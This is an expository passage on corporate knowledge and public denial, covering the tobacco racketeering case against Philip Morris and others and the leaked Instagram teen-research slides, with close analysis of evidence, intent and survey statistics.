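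She concluded that the companies had falsely denied that smoking damages health, that it is addictive, that they controlled nicotine to keep smokers addicted, that they marketed to young people, and that secondhand smoke causes disease. She also found that they had misrepresented light cigarettes as less harmful and had suppressed documents and research, partly through their lawyers. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2016), she later described the evidence for an illegal racketeering enterprise as "overwhelming".

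The government failed to prove that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. On youth marketing, Kessler found that the companies committed fraud by falsely denying that they marketed to young people, not by the marketing itself. A company that openly advertised to teenagers would not have committed this fraud, though it might have broken other laws.

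By the end, the case against Liggett was the smallest against any manufacturer. Liggett presumably knew much the same things as its competitors, but it had stopped denying them. It had admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, put disclosures on its packs and cooperated with the government. Kessler held that it had withdrawn from the conspiracy, and she imposed no injunction on it.

### Cullman's interview and Wakeham's information

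The easiest way to see how Kessler matched public statements to internal knowledge is to follow one example.

In a 1971 television interview, Joseph Cullman III, the president of Philip Morris, denied that cigarettes were a health hazard to pregnant women or their infants.

Kessler then noted that two years before the interview, Helmut Wakeham, the head of research, had given Cullman information that contradicted what Cullman later said.

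She considered the information and the denial together and counted the interview among the instances in which company representatives had "willfully" stated something they knew to be untrue. The D.C. Circuit cited it as an example of direct evidence. The man who made the denial had himself received the information on the same subject beforehand, so nobody had to combine the knowledge of different employees.

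Wakeham's information proves that Cullman had notice, but it doesn't strictly prove that he believed Wakeham or that he had seen nothing more reassuring in the two years that followed. Still, Cullman denied the hazard to viewers, without saying that the evidence was mixed or that he disagreed with his own head of research. To defend that denial as honest, the company would have needed to explain why he had rejected what Wakeham told him, and the appeal judges mention no such explanation. Whether smoking does harm pregnancies was a separate question for medical evidence.

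Few of the other matches were this close. In 1977 Alexander Holtzman, a Philip Morris lawyer, sent Cullman a "warning" that a research project funded by several of the companies had concluded that cigarette smoke causes emphysema. This shows that bad news reached the president, but the appeal judges did not pair it with anything he said afterwards. Reynolds scientists wrote that the presence of carcinogens in cigarettes was "now well established", and twenty-eight years later a Reynolds press release called the link between smoking and disease "an open controversy". These statements came from different people a generation apart, and a carcinogen in smoke is not quite the same thing as a disease in smokers, so the pair by itself proves rather little about what whoever wrote the press release believed.

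Some papers concerned the industry's public position itself. William Kloepfer, who ran public relations at the Tobacco Institute, one of the two trade organizations, wrote to its president about the industry's "basic position", warning that critics could accuse the industry of "making false or misleading statements" to sell cigarettes and that a finding to that effect was possible. The appeal judges called this an admission. Read strictly, Kloepfer was warning about what others might conclude, which a nervous publicist could do even if he thought the position was true. His warning is much better evidence that the Institute's president knew of the risk and carried on.

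### The 1978 memo on low-tar cigarettes

The companies knew that switching to low-tar cigarettes does little or nothing for a smoker's health, but most of their customers did not. A person addicted to nicotine who switches to a weaker cigarette tends to puff more often, inhale more deeply, hold the smoke in longer, cover the ventilation holes with a finger or smoke more cigarettes. Researchers call this compensation, and it increases the smoker's intake of tar as well as nicotine.

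A 1978 memorandum at BATCo, Brown & Williamson's British affiliate, reported the company's own research finding that "a majority of habitual smokers compensate for changed delivery". Smokers who chose a brand with a lower delivery than their usual one would increase their intake of tar and gases to get the same amount of nicotine.

The author reported this as a finding, without the "if" that Reynolds had relied on in the Teague memorandum. The finding also contradicted the sales message that light brands were less harmful. Kessler found that the companies ran large campaigns to promote this message and had known for decades that light brands offered no meaningful reduction in risk.

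On its own, the memo shows only what someone at BATCo knew, and BATCo argued that it had acted entirely outside the United States. Kessler found that BATCo had carried out sensitive nicotine research abroad for Brown & Williamson and secretly shared the results. To establish what the other companies knew, she needed their own documents. Their internal reports showed that they understood compensation and had studied how to make light brands satisfy addicted smokers while still advertising them as low in tar.

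The companies compared light cigarettes to low-fat cookies, arguing that everyone understands a person can still take in a lot of fat by eating enough of the cookies. The D.C. Circuit rejected the comparison because people can count cookies, whereas compensation is largely subconscious. It quoted a passage Kessler had drawn from the companies' own documents, about a smoker who "will subconsciously adjust his puff volume and frequency". A smoker could smoke the same number of cigarettes as before without noticing any change.

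The companies also argued that "light" only expressed in words the tar ratings that the Federal Trade Commission had approved. The appeal judges answered that the Commission had allowed factual statements of tar and nicotine content but had never endorsed the word. The word was also not reliably accurate, since Kessler had found that some light cigarettes contained more tar than regular cigarettes of another brand from the same company.

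### William Farone's testimony

A memo rarely shows whether anyone but its author agreed with it. William Farone, one of the two former Philip Morris scientists whose statements the FDA had used, could help show whether others had agreed.

Philip Morris hired Farone in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette. He told Kessler that there was "widespread acceptance that smoking caused disease" and that he had never talked with a scientist at the company who said otherwise. When he discussed the evidence with executives, they did not challenge it but asked how the company could or should respond. He thought his job was an implicit admission, since a company that believed its cigarettes were safe would have had no reason to hire someone to make safer ones.

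He also testified that executives, scientists and marketing people all accepted that nicotine was mainly responsible for addiction to smoking. He said that Philip Morris and the rest of the industry understood compensation better than outside scientists did and kept that understanding to themselves. His colleagues, including his supervisors, tried to restrict any public acknowledgment of it.

This testimony makes it much harder to dismiss a paper as one employee's view. It is also better evidence than Farone's earlier statement to the FDA, because the companies could cross-examine him in front of Judge Kessler, who would decide the case. She found him "impressive and credible as both a fact and expert witness".

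His evidence still had limits. The appeal judges wrote that he had worked at Philip Morris for eighteen years, but it was apparently eight, since he joined in 1976 and the FDA recorded that he left in 1984. He arrived five years after Cullman's 1971 interview and could not say what Cullman had believed at the time. He had also worked for only one of the defendants, so Kessler relied mostly on documents and other witnesses to determine what people at Reynolds or Lorillard thought.

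### How the appeal court inferred intent

Philip Morris USA's *Response and Reply Brief for Defendants-Appellants* opens its argument by objecting that Kessler had based specific intent on "collective knowledge". The companies argued that she had shown that a public statement contradicted something known somewhere in the company, but not that any particular person believed the statement was false when making it.

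The D.C. Circuit largely agreed with them about the law: a court must look at the state of mind of the individuals who "made, ordered, or approved" the statement. But a court may infer that state of mind from the circumstances, and the judges described a pattern that is enough:

1. Research inside the company repeatedly shows something, for example that smoking is addictive.
2. People inside the company repeatedly acknowledge it in memos.
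3. The chief executive or another senior officer then tells the public the opposite.

A judge or jury may infer from these three facts that the speaker intended to defraud, even without proof that the memos reached the speaker. The law then attributes that intent to the company.

The inference depends heavily on who was speaking. Most of the people who made the false statements were chief executives, vice presidents and heads of research, and Kessler thought it "absurd to believe" that people of that rank did not know their statements were false. Executives also relied on the research to plan strategy, develop products and write advertisements. The inference would be much weaker for a junior press officer, a study marginal to the company's work, or a single memo that nobody had followed up.

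The judges also reasoned that an executive who contradicted such pervasive knowledge had at least shown reckless disregard for the truth, which they held was enough for fraud here. An executive would therefore have gained little by deliberately not reading the research.

The companies had a point about Kessler's opinion, which in places read as if a company could have a "collective intent" made up of what different employees knew. The appeal judges said they were "dubious" of that theory and cited decisions including *Bank of New England* itself to support their doubts. But they didn't have to rule on it, because Kessler had also found that the executives themselves knew, and the judges were satisfied that this was enough to uphold her judgment.

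The three-step inference and the theory of collective intent both rely on memos that the speaker may never have seen, but they differ in how the company can respond. Under the three-step inference, the company can try to show that the speaker was not told about the research or had good reason to disagree with the researchers. Neither argument would help under a theory of collective intent. The distinction mattered a year later, when the same court rejected pooled knowledge in the SAIC case.

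The appeal judges held only that Kessler was allowed to draw the inference. They had to accept her findings of fact unless these were clearly wrong, and on one issue they said they might not have reached all the same conclusions. Another judge with the same documents might have demanded closer matches like Cullman's. The complaint that no guilty individual had been identified has some force against the weaker pairs, such as the Reynolds press release, but very little against the case as a whole, in which senior people at several companies repeated the same denials for decades.

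### Whether the documents contained anything new

Peter Rowell, a pharmacologist at the University of Louisville who had studied nicotine for more than thirty years, testified for the defense. In Philip Morris USA's *Joint Defendants' Written Direct Examination of Peter P. Rowell, Ph.D*, the companies asked him whether their internal documents showed that they had known things about nicotine that were missing from the published literature.

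In 1995 a lawyer at Jones Day had asked him to write a history of published nicotine research. He and a colleague, Lawrence Carr, read more than 1,000 articles over almost two years. He turned to the companies' papers only afterwards, and compared them with that history.

Rowell concluded that most of the papers contained no data or sound experiments, only their authors' "opinions or hypotheses", so he left them out of his search for scientific findings. He also concluded that the companies' research did not show that they knew of any addictive properties of nicotine before the public scientific community did.

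His conclusions call for caution because the companies' lawyers supplied the documents, apart from some that he asked for, and he had earned about $175,000 from tobacco litigation by the end of 2004. But most of what the lawyers gave him came from lists that state attorneys general had drawn up when they sued the industry, which should have favored the case against the companies. In 1999 he also searched the companies' document website to check that he had missed nothing significant. This does not prove him right, but he was not relying only on documents that favored the companies.

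By contrast, Kessler found that the companies had recognized nicotine as an addictive drug "decades before the scientific community did".

Even if Rowell was right on this point, his evidence did not answer the charge of fraud. He was looking for discoveries, so he set aside papers in which employees only expressed opinions. To prove fraud, the government had to show what those employees believed, and their opinions were the best evidence of that. A memo that accepts a published finding contains no new science, but it makes a later public denial by the company very hard to defend. Rowell's evidence counts for more against the separate charge that the companies had hidden research, because scientists lose less when a company hides something already in print.

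He also confirmed that nobody had asked him to address compensation, the subject on which there was the strongest evidence that the companies were ahead of outside scientists.

### Open debate and secondhand smoke

The companies said that their denials were good-faith opinions on one side of a scientific debate. This defense was most plausible for secondhand smoke. Kessler herself had found that no consensus existed until the Surgeon General's 1986 report, and the companies could point to some scientists who remained doubtful even after that.

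The D.C. Circuit considered this irrelevant. A person can commit fraud by asserting something they believe to be false, even if scientists have not settled the question. The relevant evidence was therefore what people in the industry had themselves concluded.

That evidence varied in quality. In 1980 a Philip Morris scientist reviewed a paper reporting that secondhand smoke damaged the airways of nonsmokers. The scientist found "little to criticize" and called the paper "an excellent piece of work which could be very damaging", but this was just one reviewer's candid opinion. In 1982 a research facility that Philip Morris sponsored concluded that the smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more irritating or toxic than the smoke that smokers inhale. This was a research finding, but it doesn't show how much of that smoke a nonsmoker breathes in.

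The third example, which was much more damaging, concerned an independent 1981 study that found a correlation between secondhand smoke and lung cancer. The Tobacco Institute claimed in advertisements and press releases that the study contained a statistical error. Kessler found that industry consultants had told the Institute, Reynolds and Brown & Williamson that the Institute knew there was no error and that the study was correct. The public claim and the private knowledge concerned the same calculation, which leaves hardly any room for a difference of scientific opinion.

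On appeal, the companies did not dispute the accuracy of these findings. They argued only that the facts had been public and that scientists had not yet agreed about them.

### The meaning of "addiction"

The companies also said that Kessler had treated a dispute over the meaning of "addiction" as fraud. The meaning had changed, as Mars and Ling found when they traced the competing definitions used in tobacco litigation, so a company that kept to the older definition was not necessarily lying.

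The D.C. Circuit accepted that the definition of addiction had shifted but pointed to what the companies had told people about quitting. In 1982 the Tobacco Institute issued a press release comparing the attachment to smoking with attachments to tennis, jogging, candy and hamburgers. In 1997 the chief executive of Philip Morris testified that cigarettes were much more like Gummi Bears, which he liked and missed when he went without. Both comparisons were misleading under any definition of addiction, because cigarettes are harder to give up than candy.

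In 1974 a Philip Morris scientist told the company's president that calling smoking a habit was "simply not an adequate explanation". In 1981 a Philip Morris executive wrote in an article that the body "builds up a requirement" for cigarettes. Several industry lawyers were dismayed that he had published this, but none of them said he was wrong. The appeal judges also cited Addison Yeaman's 1963 memo, which by then had been public for more than a decade.

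Some industry representatives had gone further and testified that nicotine caused neither addiction nor "dependence", so the companies could hardly rely on the ambiguity of one word. The judges added that a partly true statement can still be fraudulent if the speaker means it to mislead.

### What the public already knew

The companies' last main defense was that everyone knew smoking was dangerous, so nobody would have believed their denials. They argued that the denials therefore could not have been "material", which in fraud law means important to a reasonable person making a decision.

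The D.C. Circuit replied that a statement is material if its subject would matter to a reasonable buyer, whether or not the buyer would believe it. The risk of cancer matters to someone deciding whether to smoke. The judges also observed that the companies kept denying the link between smoking and cancer for decades, which suggests that the companies thought it mattered too.

This is a sound answer in a government case, because the fraud statutes punish a scheme whether or not it succeeds, so the government did not have to prove that anyone bought cigarettes because of the denials. It would be less complete in a lawsuit by a smoker who claimed to have relied on the companies' statements, since the smoker's own knowledge could matter a great deal. The defense never worked well for light cigarettes, because smokers were unaware of their own habit.

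The argument was also hard to reconcile with the one about open debate. The companies claimed that the dangers of smoking were too well known for anyone to believe their denials, but they defended some of those denials by saying the science had been unsettled. Both claims can be true of different hazards at different times, but each has to be argued for a particular hazard and year.

### What happened to the documents

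The remedies were mild compared with the findings. During the trial, the D.C. Circuit had ruled that the government could not use RICO to make the companies hand over their past profits, because the law allows only orders that prevent future violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that Kessler lamented that this ruling had limited the remedies she could order.

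She did order the companies to publish corrective statements about smoking and to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar". She also ordered them to create depositories where the government and the public could read all the industry documents disclosed in litigation. Anyone who suspects that a lawyer or judge has quoted a memo unfairly can read the whole memo there.

The government had also wanted the companies to make public all the "health and safety risk information" about their products in their own files, whether or not it had come up in a lawsuit. Kessler refused. The appeal judges reported the refusal without giving her reasons, and neither the government nor the health groups that had joined the case challenged it. She also refused to appoint a monitor to investigate and restructure the companies, on the ground that this would give a judge's powers to someone who was not a judge.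 The government appealed that decision and lost.

The appeal judges sent four parts of Kessler's order back for changes, none of which concerned the depositories. In June 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear appeals from either side, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*, and Kessler's court began to carry out the order. The order gave the public access to documents that litigants had already obtained, but the companies did not have to release research that no one had requested.

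## The Facebook Files and Instagram's research on teenagers

Facebook's research on teenagers became public in September 2021 because an employee had photographed it, not through a lawsuit or subpoena. Facebook, now called Meta, owns Instagram. The documents were mostly slide decks from 2019 to 2021 in which company researchers summarized surveys and focus groups. They are good evidence of what teenagers told the company, but much weaker evidence of how Instagram affects them.

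### How the papers got out

Frances Haugen, a data scientist, joined Facebook in 2019 to work on political misinformation. She began talking to Jeff Horwitz, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, around the time the company broke up her team. They first met that December on a hiking trail in Oakland, according to Deccan Herald.

Frances Haugen browsed Workplace, Facebook's internal social network, and photographed the pages with her phone because downloading them would have been more likely to arouse suspicion, according to Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook* (2021). Her lawyers said that a large share of Facebook's employees could open most, if not all, of the same documents. The research therefore circulated within the company, but executives who could have opened it did not necessarily do so.

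Haugen had never worked on Instagram. In *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022), the two recall her last weeks at the company, when Horwitz visited her in Puerto Rico and asked questions while she searched for documents. He said he could never tell her to take a particular document, but admitted that he had been pushing her. Haugen said she saw the disclosures as being about people dying in countries where Facebook is the internet, not about teenage mental health, and that she learned from his questions what else the public wanted to know. The choice of documents probably reflects his judgment as well as hers.

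Haugen left Facebook in May 2021. On 14 September, *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) described the Instagram research. The article was part of a Wall Street Journal series called the Facebook Files. Haugen also took documents to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, and her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell their investors. She identified herself on television on 3 October. Two days later, she testified to the Senate that Facebook was "hiding its research from public scrutiny" (Fortune, 2021).

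An SEC whistleblower can collect 10 to 30 percent of what a company has to pay, so Haugen had a financial interest in the outcome. That could have affected which papers she chose, but not what her colleagues had written in them. There was also no need to argue about whether the papers were genuine. According to Input's *Facebook publishes heavily annotated research on Instagram's toxicity*, Facebook itself released two of the decks in late September, with its own notes on the slides, after the *Journal* warned that it was about to publish them.

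### The slide about body image

The most quoted line was the headline of a November 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

In the notes to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* (2019), the company described how its researchers had got this figure. They surveyed Instagram users aged 13 and over in six countries, including the United States, India and Brazil, about 22 "hard life moments" such as loneliness, family stress and sleep problems. The survey had two steps:

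1. Each person answered yes-or-no questions about six of the 22 experiences, which the survey picked at random. The questions covered the past 30 days and did not mention Instagram.
2. Anyone who said yes at least once then answered further questions about one of those experiences. One question was whether Instagram had made it a lot better, a little better, a little worse or a lot worse, or had had no impact.

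Only girls who had already reported a body-image problem were asked whether Instagram had made it worse. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021), Pratiti Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, wrote that 22 percent of these girls said Instagram made them feel better about the problem and 45.5 percent said it made no difference. The remaining 32.5 percent are the "one in three" who said Instagram made it worse.

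Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the question, so the "one in three" figure represents fewer than 50 girls across six countries. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to about two-fifths. This sample was not random, and the researchers had not adjusted for people who did not respond.

To turn the figure into a share of all girls, one has to multiply it by the share who had a body-image problem, which Raychoudhury did not give in her post. If that share was 40 percent, 400 of every 1,000 girls would have had the problem. Of those 400, 130 would have said that Instagram made it worse, 88 that it made it better and 182 that it made no difference. The girls who said Instagram made it worse would then be 32.5 percent of those with the problem but 13 percent of all girls.

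Raychoudhury complained that the *Journal* had not made this distinction explicit. The complaint is only partly fair, because Wells and colleagues wrote immediately after the quotation that the slide summarized research about girls "who experience the issues". Facebook's own researchers had left that condition out of their headline. They put it back in a March 2020 presentation, where they wrote that 32 percent of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse "when they felt bad about their bodies". The 32 percent figure appears to be the same result reported again rather than confirmation from a second study.

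The percentage of all girls is smaller, but it isn't automatically the better figure. It shows how common the complaint is, while the percentage of girls who were already struggling is more useful for deciding whom to protect. If a medicine made asthma worse for a third of the asthmatics who took it, its maker could not dismiss the problem by including patients without asthma in the calculation.

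More importantly, the *Journal* left out that the same slide covered twelve problems, and that for eleven of them, more of the girls affected said Instagram made things better than said it made things worse. Among girls who had felt lonely, for example, 51 percent said better and 13 percent said worse. The previous slide's headline was that Instagram was more likely to make things better than worse. Reporters who quoted the slide's bad result should have mentioned the other eleven results.

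### The teenagers with suicidal thoughts

Wells and colleagues also reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of British and 6 percent of American users traced the desire to kill themselves to Instagram. These figures come from a different study, the "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive", which Facebook (2019) circulated internally that October. The researchers surveyed 1,296 teenagers in the United States and 1,309 in Britain, all Instagram users with up-to-date email addresses.

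The survey asked, "In the past month, have you felt or experienced any of the following?" Respondents could tick any of twelve feelings, including "Feeling like you wanted to kill yourself". Those who ticked at least one were then asked whether any of these feelings had started on Instagram.

When calculating the slide's percentages, the researchers excluded everyone who had such feelings but said none had started on Instagram. Facebook said in its notes that this exclusion alone roughly doubled the figures. If so, the *Journal*'s sentence was wrong even about teenagers with suicidal thoughts, although the reporters may not have been able to tell that from the slide.

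The notes also show that 16 teenagers across the two countries said they had suicidal thoughts that started on Instagram. If those 16 made up between 6 and 13 percent of the group on the slide, that group had between about 120 and 270 members. If leaving people out of that group doubled the percentages, about 250 to 530 of the teenagers surveyed had suicidal thoughts. These estimates are rough, partly because the researchers may have weighted the percentages on the slide.

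| Group | Approximate size | The 16 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers with suicidal thoughts who said at least one of their bad feelings started on Instagram | 120–270 | 6–13% |
| All teenagers with suicidal thoughts | 250–530 | 3–6.5% |
| All teenagers surveyed | 2,605 | 0.6% |

Facebook rounded the last figure up to "about 1%" in its notes. Antigone Davis, its global head of safety, told senators it was 0.5%, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook research shows company knew of Instagram harm to teens, senators say* (2021).

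Other people left out the denominator. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Ed Markey said that 6 percent of American teenage users traced their desire to kill themselves to Instagram, according to the transcript in Rev's *Facebook Head of Safety Testimony on Mental Health Effects* (2021). KFF Health News' press digest, *Facebook, Instagram's Influence On Kids' Mental Health Unites Senators*, repeated the claim about "all teenage users", which overstated the result about tenfold.

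Haugen's lawyers seem to have made a similar mistake. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes their filing as saying that 13.5 percent of teenage girls on Instagram say it makes thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse. This figure apparently comes from the six-country survey, and it covers only girls who already had such thoughts. Davis (2021), in *Testimony of Antigone Davis*, said that 38 percent of those girls thought Instagram made things better and 49 percent thought it had no impact, which leaves 13 percent.

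Facebook was right that this survey was too sparse for population estimates, because sixteen answers from a non-random sample cannot support them. Still, 0.6 percent of the roughly 22 million American teenagers who were logging on to Instagram each day would be about 130,000 people.

The question was also limited to where a feeling had started. A teenager might have first felt suicidal after reading a cruel message on Instagram from a classmate who could have sent it some other way. Lifehacker asked what those 16 teenagers' lives would have been like in a world without social media, which nobody can answer from a survey of Instagram users alone.

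### Forty teenagers in focus groups

"Teens blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression," the researchers wrote on another slide in the same deck. They added that this reaction was "unprompted and consistent across all groups".

Facebook had recruited the groups' 40 teenagers, from the United States and Britain, because they were struggling with body image, low mood or similar problems. In its discussion guide, Facebook told moderators to ask how social media might "make someone's mental health worse", which casts doubt on the word "unprompted", although the teenagers may have raised the subject before the moderators asked. Raychoudhury pointed out that the same teenagers described Instagram's overall effects on them as positive.

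In its notes on the two decks, the company disowned much of its researchers' wording. It called the causal language in the body-image headline "myopic," objected to the word "effect" on another slide, and pointed out that two labels on a third were swapped. It is uncomfortable to see a company criticize its employees' work two years later, after that work had become embarrassing, but its points about method are correct.

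### Facebook's defense of its research

Nick Clegg, Facebook's vice president of global affairs, responded within days of the first articles with *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021). He mainly disputed the accusation that Facebook ignored research it found inconvenient. He said this accusation depended on "cherry-picking selective quotes from individual pieces of leaked material". On teenagers, he said only that research on social media and well-being was new and unsettled. Instagram's *Using research to improve your experience* described that research in almost the same words.

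Raychoudhury gave a better reason for caution. She wrote that the researchers were looking for things to improve, "which is why the worst possible results are highlighted in the internal slides". The documents were therefore tilted toward bad news even before Haugen or the *Journal* selected any of them. The same caution applies to any company's safety research.

But Facebook also cited the research selectively. Its favorite statistic, that Instagram helped more girls than it hurt on eleven of twelve problems, came from the same survey whose weaknesses it was pointing out. Girls' opinions in a small survey are no better evidence that Instagram helps them than that it harms them. In its notes to the first deck, Facebook reported that fewer than 200 people had answered a follow-up question about suicide and self-injury, so the 38 percent of teenage girls who said Instagram helped with such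 thoughts were probably a few dozen people at most.

Raychoudhury also wrote that teenagers were "roughly 3 times" more likely to say that Instagram made them feel better about their lives than worse. The US figures in her footnote are 346 for better and 137 for worse, a ratio of about 2.5.

The complaint about small samples applied to only some of the research. Blumenthal told the hearing about a December 2020 survey of more than 50,000 users, in which teenagers and women reported more trouble with body image and appearance comparison. He also quoted company researchers who had found "substantial evidence" that experiences on Instagram and Facebook make body dissatisfaction worse. In 2021 the company surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched their answers with its own records of how long they had spent on Instagram and what they had seen. These were still surveys, but their results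 did not rest on the answers of only 40 unhappy teenagers. Facebook released only two slide decks, both from 2019. The *Journal* then published six, according to Gizmodo.

One internal study did test cause and effect. In a pilot called Project Daisy, Facebook hid the number of "likes" on people's photos, because teenagers in focus groups had said these counts made them anxious. "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures," employees told Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, in 2020. This result supports the company's warning about self-reports, since removing the feature the teenagers had blamed made no measurable difference. The executives' reasons for offering the change anyway reflect less well on the company. They argued for it partly because the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared. But when the change was released in May 2021, Adam Mosseri,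 the head of Instagram, said publicly that it did not do much for how people felt.

### What outside researchers thought

Psychologists already disagreed about social media's effects on teenagers before the leak, and they interpreted the slides in line with their existing views. Jean Twenge of San Diego State University, who had published research finding that social media harms some young people, told Wells and colleagues that the findings could be a turning point. She said that anyone who thought R. J. Reynolds should have been more truthful about lung cancer should probably think Facebook should be more open about links to depression in girls. This is a reasonable argument for disclosure, but it goes too far as a comparison of evidence, because doctors had established by other means that smoking causes lung cancer, while Facebook's surveys did not even measure clinical depression.

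Angela Guarda, who directs the eating-disorders program at Johns Hopkins Hospital, estimated that social media played a role in the disorders of about half her patients. She sees people who are already ill, so her estimate is weak evidence about teenagers in general, but it fits the pattern in the slides, where most complaints came from teenagers who were already struggling. The campaign group Fairplay wrote that there was "no misrepresentation of research here", which is too generous given what happened to the suicide figures.

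Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, had evidence against taking such answers literally. In a 2020 study, she and her colleagues also asked teenagers whether social media or their phones harmed their mental health, and most said yes. But the researchers found little or no connection between the teenagers' use and objective measures of well-being. Feifer, who recounts this in a newsletter, quotes the suggestion that media coverage and disapproving adults have taught teenagers to believe social media is bad for them.

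This is probably the best objection to the slides as evidence of harm, but it does not settle the matter, because Odgers was describing teenagers as a whole. An app could make a minority feel worse, help some others and leave the average almost unchanged. *No One Knows Exactly What Social Media Is Doing to Teens* (The Atlantic, 2024) reports that the effects of social media appear to depend heavily on who is using it. In the article, Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge blames part of the confusion on science that is not precise enough.

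Facebook executives liked to cite studies from the Oxford Internet Institute that had found little correlation between social media use and depression. But Andrew Przybylski, who led those studies, did not think the question was settled, and he complained that the companies held the data independent scientists needed. "People talk about Instagram like it's a drug," he said. "But we can't study the active ingredient." Facebook was right that outside research was inconclusive, but it was partly responsible because it held data that researchers needed.

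Publication helped a little by letting Fitton, Read and Thompson examine the slides together with the company's notes three years after the original study (*Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health*, 2022).

### Which replies answer which accusation

Facebook's objections to the research methods seriously weaken the claim that the slides prove Instagram harms teenagers. The researchers had no comparison group of teenagers who did not use Instagram. They asked people what had caused their feelings, which people judge badly. Some of the groups were tiny. To prove harm, a plaintiff would need outside studies, as with the air-freshener memo.

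The same objections do little to weaken the evidence that Facebook had notice of possible harm. About a third of the girls with body-image problems said that Instagram made those problems worse, and even if they were mistaken, Facebook had been warned. At the hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar asked Davis whether she had been aware of the body-image findings before the *Journal* published them. After some hesitation, Davis answered, "Yes, I was."

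The denominator matters to notice only because it affects what the company had notice of. Through these two decks, Facebook had notice that some teenagers who were already struggling thought Instagram made things worse, particularly their feelings about their bodies, but not that Instagram was "toxic" for teenage girls in general.

Some of Facebook's other replies help to prove notice. Davis testified that the company had a long record of using its research to change its products, and gave the example of a special way to report posts about eating disorders. If so, people at Facebook had read the research and taken it seriously enough to act on it. Raychoudhury wrote that the slides were for people who understood their limitations, which makes it hard to argue that nobody important had understood the slides. In its notes to the first deck, Facebook said it had concluded from the research that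 social comparison and body image were "important issues for users".

Knowledge is harder to prove, because it depends on what people at the company believed. "We make body image issues worse" presumably reflected its writers' belief that Instagram did some harm, although Facebook called the wording shorthand. Given the eleven favorable results, an executive who read the whole deck could honestly have concluded that Instagram did struggling teenagers more good than harm.

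### What the company had told the public

At a congressional hearing in March 2021, Zuckerberg said that, in the research he had seen, using social apps to connect with people "can have positive mental-health benefits". In May, Mosseri told reporters that Instagram's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small".

Neither statement flatly contradicts the 2019 slides. Most of the girls' answers were positive or neutral, and the Oxford researchers had also found a small average effect. The comparison with tobacco is weaker here than the senators suggested. When Joseph Cullman of Philip Morris denied that smoking was a hazard in pregnancy, his own head of research had given him information to the contrary. Zuckerberg had received a presentation in 2020 that cited the Instagram research, but the cited material was a mixed set of opinions from teenagers. He had also told Jonathan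 Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University and a prominent critic of social media, that the research literature was contradictory and did not clearly show harm. They spoke in or after 2019, well before the leak, which suggests that Zuckerberg did not invent his public position for Congress.

Still, Zuckerberg had mentioned only the good half, and the slides can't reveal whether he meant to mislead anyone by it.

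An exchange of letters in August 2021 looks worse for the company. Blumenthal and Senator Marsha Blackburn asked whether Facebook's research had ever found that its products could harm the mental health of children or teenagers. Facebook replied that it was "not aware of a consensus among studies or experts" about how much screen time was too much. Blumenthal later called this "simply untrue". The statement may well have been accurate, but it was evasive because the senators had asked about harm, not screen time. Facebook did tell them that it had internal research, but it withheld the findings, saying that it kept the research confidential to encourage frank discussion.

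Raychoudhury and Davis both denied that the company had hidden anything, saying it had talked publicly about the strengths and weaknesses of social media for more than a decade. That fairly answers the claim that the slides revealed a wholly unknown danger, but it does not explain why senators who asked about the research got six pages without any of the studies. Similarly, when Mosseri and his staff briefed Haidt at the company's headquarters in January 2020, a few months after the two decks, nobody suggested to him that Facebook had internal research showing a problem.

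The complaint to the SEC about teenagers accused Facebook of misleading its investors. It relied on Zuckerberg's testimony that he did not believe his platforms harmed children. Because this was a statement of belief, the SEC would have had to show that he believed otherwise.

Investors made similar claims in a lawsuit led by Ohio's largest public pension fund. Courthouse News reported that Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín let their claims about Instagram and children go ahead. She contrasted the internal research with Mosseri's description of the effects on teenage girls as "bi-directional", meaning small and both good and bad. At that stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she did not have to decide whether the research was sound. Jurors had to consider Meta's internal papers more closely in the trials of 2026.

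### The incentive not to look

On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified, Zuckerberg sent his employees a note, which appears in full in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More* (2021). He repeated the point about eleven of twelve problems and asked why a company that wanted to ignore research would pay for so much of it. He also warned that attacks on companies that study their own effects would lead others to conclude that "it's safer not to look at all".

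A company that never surveys teenagers has no damaging internal findings, so a plaintiff has a harder time proving that it had notice. The law only partly discourages companies from avoiding such research. Some statutes treat deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard as a substitute for knowledge, but a competitor that had never thought to ask would still be in a better position than Facebook.

The senators and the *Journal* objected that Facebook had kept the results to itself while reassuring the public, not that it had done the research. If Facebook had published the two decks in 2019, with the notes it wrote in 2021, readers would have seen the one-in-three figure alongside its denominator and the eleven better results. Zuckerberg promised in his note to make more research public. By the end of that month, according to a former employee cited by Business Report, Facebook had begun to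 limit which documents its staff could open.

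## Lawyers' control of company research at tobacco firms and Meta

Facebook made leaks harder by limiting which documents its staff could open, but a company sued in court must still hand over relevant documents in discovery, however few people have read them. Attorney-client privilege does offer protection, so a company can run research through its lawyers to try to keep the research, or at least the reasons for it, out of court. The cigarette companies did this for decades, and judges have recently disagreed about whether Meta's lawyers did something similar.

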